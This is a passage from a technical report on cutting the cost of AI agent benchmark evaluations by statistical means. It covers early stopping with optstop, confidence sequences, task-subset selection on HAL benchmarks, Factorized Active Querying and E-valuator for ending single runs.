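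In agent tests, the easiest chance event to correct for is the choice of task. If the tester draws tasks at random from a large pool, each task's chance of being drawn is known, and the old version's results can serve as the value function. If the old version averaged 90% across the pool but passed the drawn task 95% of the time, the correction subtracts 0.05 from the new version's score on that task. On the steady benchmark described earlier, differences between tasks accounted for 0.08 of the 0.09 variance, so a perfect predictor of task difficulty would cut the variance ninefold. On the flaky benchmark, the same predictor would cut the variance by only 11%.

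Luck from events during a run is harder to remove. A tester can control some of these events, such as which replies a simulated user gives or when a tool fails, and knows their probabilities. But an event must strongly affect the result to be worth correcting for. Suppose the test environment gives an agent one of two search tools at random, and the agent passes 95% of the time with one and 85% with the other. The average pass rate is 90%, so a pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.09, and the choice of tool contributes only 0.05², or 0.0025, of that. Correcting for it reduces a 102-trial test to about 99 trials.

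Most of the luck in a coding agent's run probably comes from the model's random choice of tokens. A tester who runs the model on local hardware can record the probability of every possible next token, but the correction also requires a prediction of the final outcome for each alternative at every step, and a run may contain thousands of steps. Correcting only a few important decisions would require fewer predictions. For example, the scaffold could ask the model to rate five candidate files, turn the ratings into probabilities and draw one file at random. The tester would then know the probabilities and need only five predictions for that decision. Because this changes how the agent works, the developers would have to use the same scaffold in the released product.

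The other obstacle is finding a predictor that is accurate and cheap enough. To match the median hold'em run, a single control variate would need a correlation of 0.99 with the result. A predictor that reads a half-finished patch and estimates whether it will pass the tests is unlikely to come close. If the predictor is itself a language model, its tokens also add to the cost. At a correlation of 0.5, it would have to cost less than a third as much as the trial it corrects to save any money.

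## optstop: ending repetitions once an estimate is precise enough

optstop is an open-source Python package for benchmarks where a model attempts each task several times. It ends the repetitions once the interval around the model's score is narrow enough, as poker testers can do with a player's score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, made it to work with Inspect, its testing framework. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine tests and barely changed the scores. But optstop uses Bayesian intervals, which lack the guarantee of the confidence sequences used for poker.

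### Repetitions within tasks, tasks within groups

Each benchmark task has several repetitions and belongs to a group, usually one model's results on one benchmark. optstop can end the repetitions of a single task or end a whole group, including tasks the model has not yet tried. It doesn't select the most informative tasks in advance, so any task may still run until its group ends.

For pass-or-fail results, optstop describes a group with this model:

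ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σ × zᵢ

Here θᵢ is the pass rate of task i, μ sets the level of a typical task, σ measures how much tasks differ, and zᵢ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The logarithm keeps every pass rate between 0 and 1. Before any results come in, the model assumes that a typical pass rate is probably between 5% and 95%. It then updates μ, σ and all the pass rates together. If a task has had only two repetitions and the agent passed both, the model estimates a pass rate below 100%, because it pulls each task's estimate towards those of the other tasks. This pull weakens as a task gets more repetitions, so the model can handle tasks with unequal numbers of repetitions.

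The result is a *credible interval* for the average of the θᵢ. Given the model and its starting assumptions, the average lies inside this interval with a stated probability, 97% by default.

### Narrow enough, or no longer narrowing

Under the precision rule, optstop stops when the credible interval is narrower than a target width. The default width is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points on each side. Testers can set separate targets for tasks and groups.

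A single task rarely reaches such a narrow interval. With optstop's default settings, ten passes out of ten still leave an interval about 0.25 wide, and reaching 0.05 takes nearly 60 passes in a row. With ten repetitions per task and a target of 0.05, all the savings therefore have to come from ending whole groups. AISI's *Early Stopping*, in Inspect's documentation, lists skipping a task's remaining repetitions after consistent results as a common use, but this requires a much looser target for tasks than for groups.

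The stabilisation rule is a fallback for groups whose intervals stay wide. optstop fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat and not getting steeper. An interval's width always flattens out, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, but many more trials can still narrow it substantially. An interval that is 0.10 wide after 400 trials narrows by only about 0.001 over the next ten, but another 1,200 trials would halve it. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, therefore goes too far in saying that nothing more can be learned from the data once the width stabilises.

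The stabilisation rule would not have stopped any of Pilditch's nine main tests. To see the rule stop a test, Pilditch loosened the slope threshold a hundredfold and used artificial data. Testing then stopped after 19% to 25% of the planned trials, whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005, so the rule is unsuitable for a tester who needs a particular precision.

### Twenty failures in a row

An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row and a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Finding such a success can be the main purpose of a test for dangerous abilities, because someone who can make 100 attempts with this agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

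Early stopping makes it easier to miss rare successes, because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval close to zero. When a group's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than 0.01 instead of 0.05. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

Pilditch tested the safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. The early estimate was too high because the model starts from an assumption centred on 50%, and 120 trials were too few to overcome it.

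In this test, however, the safeguard applied to estimates below 10% instead of the default 1%. If optstop compares the model's own estimate with the threshold, the default safeguard would not have applied at 120 trials, because 2.7% is above 1%. Testers looking for rare successes should raise the threshold.

They should also put the most dangerous tasks in a group of their own, which optstop allows. If an agent passes half the tasks in a mixed group, the group's average is far above 1%, and optstop may stop repeating the tasks before a rare success on a dangerous one occurs. Optstop has no corresponding safeguard for rare failures, which Pilditch considers less important for decisions. That judgment may be wrong for a release test, since an agent that deletes a customer's files once in a hundred runs can still have a pass rate of 99%.

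### Where the 57–97% comes from

Pilditch planned 2,000 trials (200 tasks, ten repetitions each) for every one of nine settings. optstop ran in *shadow mode*, which completes the whole plan and records where testing would have stopped. The shortened and full results therefore come from the same trials.

| Type of score | Benchmarks and models | Planned trials removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH Level 5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPQA Diamond and MMLU with GPT-4o | 59–84% |
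| Rating in ordered categories | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three output limits | 57–92% |
| Rating on a continuous scale | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three output limits | 93–97% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened and full evaluations differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Pilditch also compared them task by task and found the difference negligible by a preset standard in six settings, while the results in the other three were inconclusive. When all nine settings were pooled, the average difference was close to zero.

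None of these benchmarks contains long agent tasks. MATH consists of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond and MMLU of multiple-choice questions, and WritingBench of writing assignments. AISI presents optstop as a response to evaluations that use hundreds of millions of tokens, but Pilditch reports no test on one. Long trials also make stopping less exact. In one live run with short questions, testing ended 12 trials after the point shadow mode indicated, because those trials were already under way. With agents that run for hours in parallel, such leftover trials could use many tokens.

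The percentages depend heavily on how generous the original plan was. On MATH Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of the problems and optstop stopped after 318 trials, a saving of 84%. For independent trials, the ordinary formula for a 97% interval of the same width gives

n = 0.05 × 0.95 × (2.17 / 0.025)² = 358

A tester who expected a pass rate of about 5% would not have planned 2,000 trials for this precision. On GPQA Diamond, optstop stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials, a saving of 59%. The saving would have been 18% with five planned repetitions instead of ten, and there would have been none with four. In a smaller test with 100 tasks and five repetitions, optstop saved 46% and 52% on two pass-or-fail benchmarks at the same target width.

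AISI acknowledges that leaner plans may save less. The abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* in the conference programme calls the 2,000-trial design "representative", but in the version on AISI's site Pilditch calls it "illustrative" and adds that savings depend on the design.

A fixed plan of the right size does about as well as optstop. Pilditch took random subsets with as many trials as optstop had used and found that their average scores were within 0.017 of the full result for pass-or-fail tests and within 0.003 for continuous ones. The advantage of optstop is that the tester doesn't have to know the right size beforehand. For an interval 0.05 wide on a fixed set of 50 tasks, an agent as consistent as the one in *cua-speedrun* would need about 60 trials, little more than one run per task, while an erratic agent could need a thousand.

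### What a narrow interval promises

optstop guarantees only that the final interval will be narrow. Other stopping rules can guarantee that a 97% interval will contain the true value 97% of the time, even when the tester keeps checking and chooses when to stop. Others can limit wrong decisions, with a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β for a stated difference δ.

Pilditch argues that checking repeatedly does no harm, because a Bayesian result depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. This is correct, but the 97% is then an average over all the pass rates that are plausible under the starting assumptions. For an agent with a particular pass rate, the interval may contain the true value less than 97% of the time.

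In practice, stopping once the interval reaches a given width is far less harmful than stopping as soon as it excludes the target. Width depends mainly on the number of trials and only slightly on the observed success rate. Near 0% or 100%, however, a run of identical results can make the interval too narrow and end the test early.

Pilditch's simulation showed a larger problem, unrelated to stopping. With 20, 50 or 100 tasks and a fixed ten repetitions of each, 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the average for the whole population of tasks.

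The size of the shortfall suggests a simpler explanation. optstop calculates an interval for the average pass rate of the tasks in the data, but the simulation checked it against the average for all possible tasks. The interval leaves out the variance from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. In this simulation, that variance was exactly as large as the variance from run-to-run noise, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94% interval too narrow by this factor covers the true value 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

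The GPQA Diamond estimate is therefore precise only for those 198 questions. At optstop's stopping point, the interval's width implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, leaving about 0.14 for differences between tasks. An interval for new questions of the same kind would be at least 0.12 wide, no matter how many times the model repeated the original 198.

When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, none of the simulated intervals contained it, because the model keeps every task's pass rate between 0.25% and 99.75%. Pilditch also shuffled the stored trials 15 times for each pass-or-fail and continuous setting, and all 90 intervals from the shortened runs contained the full-run score. But the shortened and full runs share data, so this is weak evidence about how often the intervals contain the true pass rate. Pilditch reports no false-alarm or miss rates for decisions between agents.

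### Precise enough to report, too imprecise to choose

Suppose optstop ends the tests of two agents with pass rates of 86% and 84%, each with an interval of 2.5 points to either side. Each estimate is precise enough to report, with a standard error of about 1.15 points. But the difference between them has a standard error of 1.63 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to +5.2 points, so the agent with the lower score may well be the better one.

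If the true difference is two points, a one-sided test with α = 0.05 detects it only 34% of the time at this precision. Raising the power to 90% takes 5.7 times as many trials, or about 5,500 per agent instead of 960 if trials are independent.

optstop can also run more trials than a decision needs. For an agent with a pass rate of 0.90, an interval 0.05 wide takes about 680 independent trials, which would cost about $1,900 at the earlier price of $2.79 each. Deciding between pass rates of 0.90 and 0.80 takes 102 trials with a fixed-sample test and an average of 54 with an SPRT, so a developer who only needs a release decision would waste most of the money by waiting for optstop's default precision.

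### Paying for repeated looks

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from medical trials that accounts for repeated checks of the results. The tester decides beforehand how many times to check and applies the same stricter cut-off each time. With five checks, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The guarantee assumes independent results and samples large enough for a normal approximation.

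The researchers applied the method to stored answers from 206 models that interpret images, on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. Accepting a margin of ±2.5 points cut the number of questions by 80%, and accepting ±1.5 points cut it by about half. Stopping when further questions added little precision cut it by 44% and widened the margin by only 0.13 points.

Savings were much smaller when the aim was to find the better of two models. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, those more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark and often remained undecided after it. The method separated 76% of all pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. It could use up to 12 times as many questions as the fixed sample, although Arviv and colleagues present the higher rate as an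 advantage of adaptive testing. They also did not correct for comparing many pairs at once.

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods that test part of a fixed pool of questions can fall short of their stated confidence level when the tester repeatedly updates the confidence interval and uses it to decide when to stop. Its main example is *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which divides the questions into clusters and concentrates on those that contribute most to the uncertainty. *Cer-Eval* keeps redrawing the clusters to fit the results, then uses the same results to measure how much scores vary within each cluster. The clusters can therefore look more uniform than they are, which makes the interval too narrow.

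In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of 5%, while those from *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. This result is as much a warning about reusing data as about checking results repeatedly, and the researchers did not test optstop.

CELEUS keeps a running score of the evidence against each possible value of the model's error rate. As with the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, the score for the true value has at most a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of ever reaching 40. The interval contains every value whose score has stayed below 40. The other 2.5% of the permitted 5% error allows for the pool of questions being only a sample. To reduce noise, CELEUS predicts the results of untested questions with help from a smaller model and corrects these predictions as real results arrive, much as AIVAT corrects for luck in poker.

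On three benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than another method with the same protection against errors from repeatedly checking the results. It still needed between 3,156 and 5,840 answers for an interval 0.05 wide. When the only goal is a given precision, fixing the number of answers in advance requires fewer of them. An ordinary 95% interval 0.05 wide then needs at most 1,537 independent answers, whatever the pass rate.

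CELEUS saves agent developers only the grading, because the tested model must still answer every question in the pool before the selection begins. If an automatic judge grades the agent, nearly all the cost would remain. CELEUS also widens its interval to allow for the pool being a sample, so on a benchmark of 200 tasks the interval is at least 0.21 wide. A width of 0.05 would require a pool of more than 3,500 tasks, seven times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

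## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what a benchmark costs and how many tasks it needs

Agent benchmarks are far smaller than the pools of thousands of questions that CELEUS needs, but a single pass through one can cost more than $1,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, records these costs in detail. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

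### Why the same benchmark costs $5 or $1,600

Online Mind2Web is a set of 300 tasks on websites. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one pass through it costs between $5 and $1,610, depending on the agent. For GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the range is $7.80 to $2,829. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

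The ranges are so wide because several differences multiply together. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much per input token as GPT-5 ($15 per million against $1.25). Changing the scaffold can multiply the cost by ten, for instance if the new one sends the model more of each web page. If the tester also doubles the token limit, runs that would have hit the old limit can use twice as many tokens. Together, these differences could make a task 240 times as expensive.

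Agents that cost more to run often don't score higher. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold passed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold passed 42% for $171. Princeton University's live leaderboard, *HAL*, lists two agents that both scored 9.2% on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, although one cost $1.74 and the other $111. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it.

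Nearly all these scores come from a single run per task. Running everything eight times would cost the $320,000 mentioned earlier and still leave some comparisons unresolved. For example, the two agents on Online Mind2Web differ by 2.3 points. With one run per task, the standard error of that difference can be as large as 4 points, even if the task set is held fixed. Eight runs would reduce it to at most 1.4 points and cost about $14,000 for this pair alone, but the difference could still be due to chance.

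The prices date from September 2025, and Princeton has since stopped adding new models while it studies reliability. More recently, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) reports that running GPT-5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $225, or $0.45 per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of $3.26 per task on HAL's 50-task version of the same benchmark. The models and scaffolds differ, so the gap between the two per-task figures doesn't measure a fall in prices. GPT-5.2 Codex is also no longer among the newest models. The trial on GPT-6 Astra, priced earlier, used $2.44 of agent tokens.

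The definition of a task also affects the cost. Arena, a company that ranks models on work for real users, counts at most the first three tasks in a session. Later tasks cost more because the model has to reread the whole session, so counting them would penalise models that users stay with for longer.

### Why question sets shrink a hundredfold and agent benchmarks don't

Benchmarks with a single answer per question can be made much smaller with little change in their results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, gave nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computation. It also reports that a method called tinyBenchmarks used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to estimate scores on the full benchmark with an error of about 2%.

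Most of that 140-fold reduction is possible because MMLU has many more questions than this precision requires. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a random sample of 100 has an average error of about 4 points. Halving that error takes four times as many questions, so 400 random questions would do as well as the 100 selected ones. Selecting the questions therefore accounts for a factor of about 4, and accepting a less precise score accounts for the remaining factor of 35.

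Agent benchmarks have no such surplus. Cutting the 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini by a factor of 140 would leave less than one. Past results are also scarcer, with a few dozen agents per benchmark instead of thousands of models, and each result is noisier because the same agent can do better or worse on another run. Agents' results on different tasks are only weakly related. Ndzomga found an average correlation between tasks of 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, where a pass on one task is therefore almost no evidence about another.

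How many tasks a tester can cut from an agent benchmark depends on whether the aim is to rank agents, estimate a score or detect a regression. A subset that works for one aim can fail badly for another.

### Keeping the tasks of middling difficulty

To rank agents, Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail can't separate any two of them. If 50 of 100 agents pass a task, it separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, but if 90 pass, it separates only 900. The number of pairs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that pass. Item response theory, a statistical method used in school examinations, has the same expression for how much information one answer gives about a test-taker's ability, with p as that test-taker's chance of answering correctly.

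The data come from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven of the benchmarks are from HAL, each with 13 to 38 agents. The eighth is Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents and five attempts per task. Ndzomga always chose the tasks without using data from the agents being ranked. The table shows how well the filter's ranking and rankings from random samples of equal size correlate with the full benchmark's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order.

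| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, filter | Random sample, average | Random sample, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (assistant questions) | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (bugs) | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
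| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, roughly matching the two- to 3.5-fold saving usually quoted for it. On four of the seven benchmarks, a typical random sample ranks the agents almost as well as the filter does. The filter's advantage on those four is avoiding an unlucky draw. The last column exaggerates this risk because it shows the worst of hundreds of draws.

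The filter still ranked agents well when they used a scaffold missing from the earlier data (average correlation 0.93) or were submitted later (0.95). Predicted scores were less stable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores for new agents in general, but only 65% when the scaffold was new.

These correlations are probably too high for every method in the table. The kept tasks are part of the full benchmark, and both rankings use the same runs, so a lucky success on a kept task raises an agent's score in both. The rankings would agree less if they came from separate runs. A high correlation also depends mostly on telling good agents from bad ones. With a new scaffold, even the best method put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, and those are probably the close pairs that a developer most wants to separate.

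Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must complete the whole benchmark before the filter can be used, and about 15 before its results are stable. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a full pass costs a median of $163 and the filter saves about $95 per agent, so a team that paid for ten full passes would break even after 17 more agents. Some benchmarks also have too few tasks of medium difficulty for the filter to work well. SciCode has four, and its ranking correlation was only 0.74.

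### A good ranking, a wrong score

Asgari and colleagues used published results from ten agent benchmarks to test how well selected tasks estimate an agent's score. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, plus a version of Ndzomga's filter that starts with the tasks closest to a 50% pass rate. With a fifth of the tasks, the filter's median error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, the median errors were 20.4 and 3.0 points.

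The errors arise because the filter picks middling tasks, which are harder than average on an easy benchmark and easier than average on a hard one. A typical agent fails 27 of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified but about 40 of the 100 the filter picks, so its score comes out too low. On SWE-Bench Pro, its score comes out too high. All agents shift in roughly the same direction, so their ranking changes little. Ndzomga anticipates this shift and recommends converting the raw pass rate with a regression on earlier agents instead of reporting it directly. Asgari and colleagues measured the raw pass rate.

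Selecting varied tasks gave the best score estimates. One method, Category Partition, groups tasks by features such as repository, type and length, then takes one from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it chose 100 tasks that cost $47 to run, compared with $225 for the full set, and gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result. The method's median error was 1.8 points on this benchmark but 13.8 on USACO, where random sampling had a median error of 4.2.

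Category Partition beat random sampling on seven of the ten benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Category Partition selects one set of tasks per benchmark, while random sampling's error is averaged over 100 draws. Because a few large errors raise that average, a single random draw would also beat it nearly 60% of the time, or on about six of the ten benchmarks. Asgari and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage, but their test counts each agent as a separate observation even though all agents on a benchmark receive the same tasks.

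A method called Adaptive Random has firmer support, because its results are also averages over 100 runs. It picks each new task to be as different as possible from those already chosen, based on a numerical representation of the text. With 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the median error from 3.3 to 2.1 points. Random sampling would need about 190 tasks to do as well. On half of the benchmarks, though, its error was within about a third of a point of random sampling's, in either direction.

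Testers who want failures to study need another way to choose tasks. When a language model rated each task's difficulty in advance and the tester ran the hardest ones, 53% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified failed, nearly twice the rate for random tasks. These tasks are useful for debugging, but the score estimated from them was off by about 25 points.

### Factorized Active Querying

A tester can favour informative tasks and still get an unbiased score by correcting for the unequal selection. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, January 2026) introduces a method for this, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). It chooses questions or tasks one at a time from any fixed set with right-or-wrong results.

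It starts with a table of which earlier models passed which questions, and from this it estimates a short list of numbers, called factors, for each model and each question. One can think of a model's factors as its strengths in areas such as coding and reasoning, and of a question's factors as the strengths it requires. To predict whether a model will pass a question, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and uses a standard curve to convert the total into a probability of success. A new model starts with the average factors of the earlier models and a wide margin of uncertainty.

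FAQ then assigns each question a probability of being asked next. Early on, it favours questions whose results would most reduce the uncertainty about the new model's overall score. Later it favours questions whose outcomes are hard to predict, with weights proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of success. It also spreads a small part of the probability, typically 5%, evenly over all questions so that none is ruled out. After each result, it updates the new model's factors and all the predictions.

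Each result also gives an estimate of the full score:

estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N × q)

Here N is the number of questions and q is the probability with which FAQ chose this one. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the average prediction is 0.70. FAQ picks a question whose predicted chance of a pass is 0.5, with q = 0.002, twice what it would be if all questions were equally likely to be picked. A pass gives an estimate of 0.70 + 0.5/2 = 0.95, and a failure gives 0.70 − 0.5/2 = 0.45. The final score is the average of these estimates.

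Dividing by q removes the bias. A question with twice the usual chance of selection appears twice as often, but each appearance counts half as much. If the predictions are poor, the estimates scatter more widely but still average to the true score, as with AIVAT's corrections in poker. The 95% interval around the final score is therefore valid even if the factors are wrong. Its coverage approaches 95% as the number of results grows, so it needs a reasonably large number of them.

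Wu and colleagues tested FAQ using public leaderboard results for 4,400 models on 21,600 questions. They learned the factors from the older half of the models and evaluated the newer half. Uniform random sampling would need four to five times as many questions to give intervals as narrow as FAQ's, which contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

The gain of up to five times is relative to a weak baseline, uniform sampling. According to the paper's formula, this baseline divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, while the actual number varies by chance. This extra noise makes the variance 1/(1 − accuracy) times that of an ordinary average. For a model that answers 40% of questions correctly, a fivefold gain would be only threefold against an ordinary average. The strongest alternatives Wu and colleagues tried also used past results, and FAQ needed 1.8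 to 2.4 times fewer questions than those. On a new benchmark with no past results, FAQ had to use factors from another benchmark, and its gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32-fold.

Wu and colleagues say FAQ could also be used for agent benchmarks, but they tested it only on questions with single answers. With 500 tasks and a few dozen past agents, the factors would be much less accurate. FAQ also chooses tasks one at a time, so at 40 minutes per run, 100 runs would take almost three days. Choosing tasks in batches is still future work.

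### Stopping FAQ early

FAQ's interval is valid only if the tester fixes the number of questions in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) provides confidence sequences for the same problem, which let a tester stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Like CELEUS, the method keeps a running tally of the evidence against each possible score and discards a score once its tally is high enough.

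In this setting, favouring informative questions can produce extreme estimates. A question with a very small q rarely comes up, but dividing by q can then make the estimate enormous. Even if every question keeps at least a twentieth of its equal share, a single estimate of a score between 0 and 1 can be off by almost 20. An exact guarantee has to allow for such extremes, as the exact sequence in poker does with its bound of 200 big blinds. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple exact interval for FAQ would extend 1.57 to each side after 1,200 questions, which is too wide to be useful.

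This problem affects one of Hsu and Shekhar's two constructions, which builds up evidence by betting against each possible score and must bet cautiously when selection probabilities are small. In simulations with 500 questions, uniform selection sometimes finished sooner than their adaptive rules, and no rule was best throughout. Testing also took longer when the new model differed from the earlier ones. They used only simulated data, so they have not measured any saving for real models or agents.

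### When the new agent is better than all the old ones

Past results are least useful for predicting a new model's score when that model may surpass all earlier ones, which is often when developers most need the benchmark. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a subset of questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models, and 50 questions per new model. When old and new models came from the same mixture, taking a random sample and predicting the full score by regression reduced the error by 37% compared with the sample's plain average, and selecting the questions carefully added little.

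When the methods were fitted on the weaker models and tested on the strongest, none of the previously published ones consistently beat the plain average of a random sample. A regression fitted only on weaker models has to extrapolate to predict a higher score from results on a few questions, and its predictions become less accurate the further the new model is ahead.

The exception was a method that, like FAQ, uses past results to predict each answer and then corrects the predictions with real answers. It beat the plain average even for the strongest models, but only modestly. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also found this type of correction best for stronger models, although their own selection method did better among similar models. They advise against using their selected questions for models much better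 or worse than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail them all. FAQ's test on newer models doesn't establish how well it works on stronger ones, because a later release on that leaderboard is not necessarily a stronger model.

The same weakness affects the filter for middling tasks. Suppose an average earlier agent has a 50% chance of passing one task and a 12% chance of passing another, so the filter keeps only the first. Under the standard model of item response theory, an agent strong enough to pass the kept task 95% of the time would pass the discarded one 72% of the time. Since p(1 − p) is 0.048 for the kept task and 0.20 for the discarded one, the discarded task gives about four times as much information about this agent.

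Such a jump occurred on CORE-Bench Hard, where HAL's best result with its original scaffold was 51%. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 78% in a newer scaffold, Claude Code. Its score rose to 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, and Princeton declared the benchmark solved. An agent at that level fails about two of the 45 tasks, and the 15 tasks that the filter keeps may include neither. Ndzomga recommends a full run after a large jump in capability, but a developer who has run only the selected tasks may not know how large the jump was.

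A random sample does not have this problem. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random samples often represent a benchmark well but give different results from draw to draw. A tester can calculate this variation without past results, however strong the agent is. For example, if an agent passes 73% of SWE-bench Verified, its score on 100 random tasks will be within about 8 points of its full score 95% of the time.

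### Choosing tasks to catch a regression

None of these studies measures how often a reduced benchmark misses a regression or reports a false one. Detecting a regression is a different problem from ranking many agents, because an update may break a few tasks that almost every earlier agent passed. Suppose an update breaks a tool that an agent needs for ten easy tasks out of 100. A filter that keeps 40 tasks of medium difficulty would drop all ten and miss the damage, while a random sample of 40 would leave out all ten only 0.4% of the time.

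Tasks chosen to produce failures aren't suitable either. A new version can't do worse on a task that the old version always fails, so a developer who only wants to catch regressions can leave that task out. Leaving such tasks out saves little for an agent that passes 90% of its tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the median agent fails 73% of tasks, it could remove most of the trials, but the developer would miss improvements on the omitted tasks.

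The developer has to identify these tasks from several runs, because a single failure may be bad luck. Keeping only the tasks that the old version passed in one run can also make an unchanged agent look worse. Suppose an agent always passes 60 of 100 tasks, always fails 20 and passes the other 20 half the time. It will pass about 70 in one run. If the developer reruns the unchanged agent on those 70 tasks, it will pass about 65, so its pass rate will appear to fall from 100% to about 93%. To avoid this false alarm, the developer has to rerun the old version on the selected tasks and compare the new version with that second run.

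## Stopping a single run before it finishes

Running fewer tasks doesn't reduce the number of tokens each run uses. But a run's outcome is often clear long before it ends. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that took 45 steps to fix a bug. It made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. A tester can stop a run once its outcome seems clear and record the expected result, but some of those results will be wrong.

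### Betting against a run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns any step-by-step score of a run into a stopping rule and limits how often that rule wrongly stops a run. The scores come from a *verifier*, a model that reads the run after each step and rates its chance of success.

The test takes "this run will succeed" as its null hypothesis and bets against it, starting with a stake of 1. Suppose the verifier rates each step either good or poor. It rates 20% of steps poor in runs that end in success and 50% in runs that end in failure. A poor rating then multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a good one multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the run is heading for success, the average multiplier is

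0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

so the bet has an expected gain of zero. In a failing run the average multiplier is 1.56, and the stake tends to grow.

Statisticians call such a stake an *e-process*. It is never negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value is at most 1 whenever the betting stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, as with the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. A tester who stops each run when its stake reaches 20 therefore stops at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, however many steps they take.

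Real scores are numbers, and each depends on the ones before it, so E-valuator compares whole sequences:

stake = density of the scores so far among failed runs / their density among successful runs

No other e-process grows faster on failing runs, measured by the expected logarithm of the stake.

Sadhuka and colleagues use the term "false-alarm rate" for the share of would-be successful runs that the test stops. *False-stop rate* is a clearer name because the error concerns single runs, not the verdict on an agent.

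### Learning the odds from past runs

Nobody knows the two densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from completed runs with known results. For each step number it fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the scores so far. Bayes' rule converts the prediction into a stake:

stake = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

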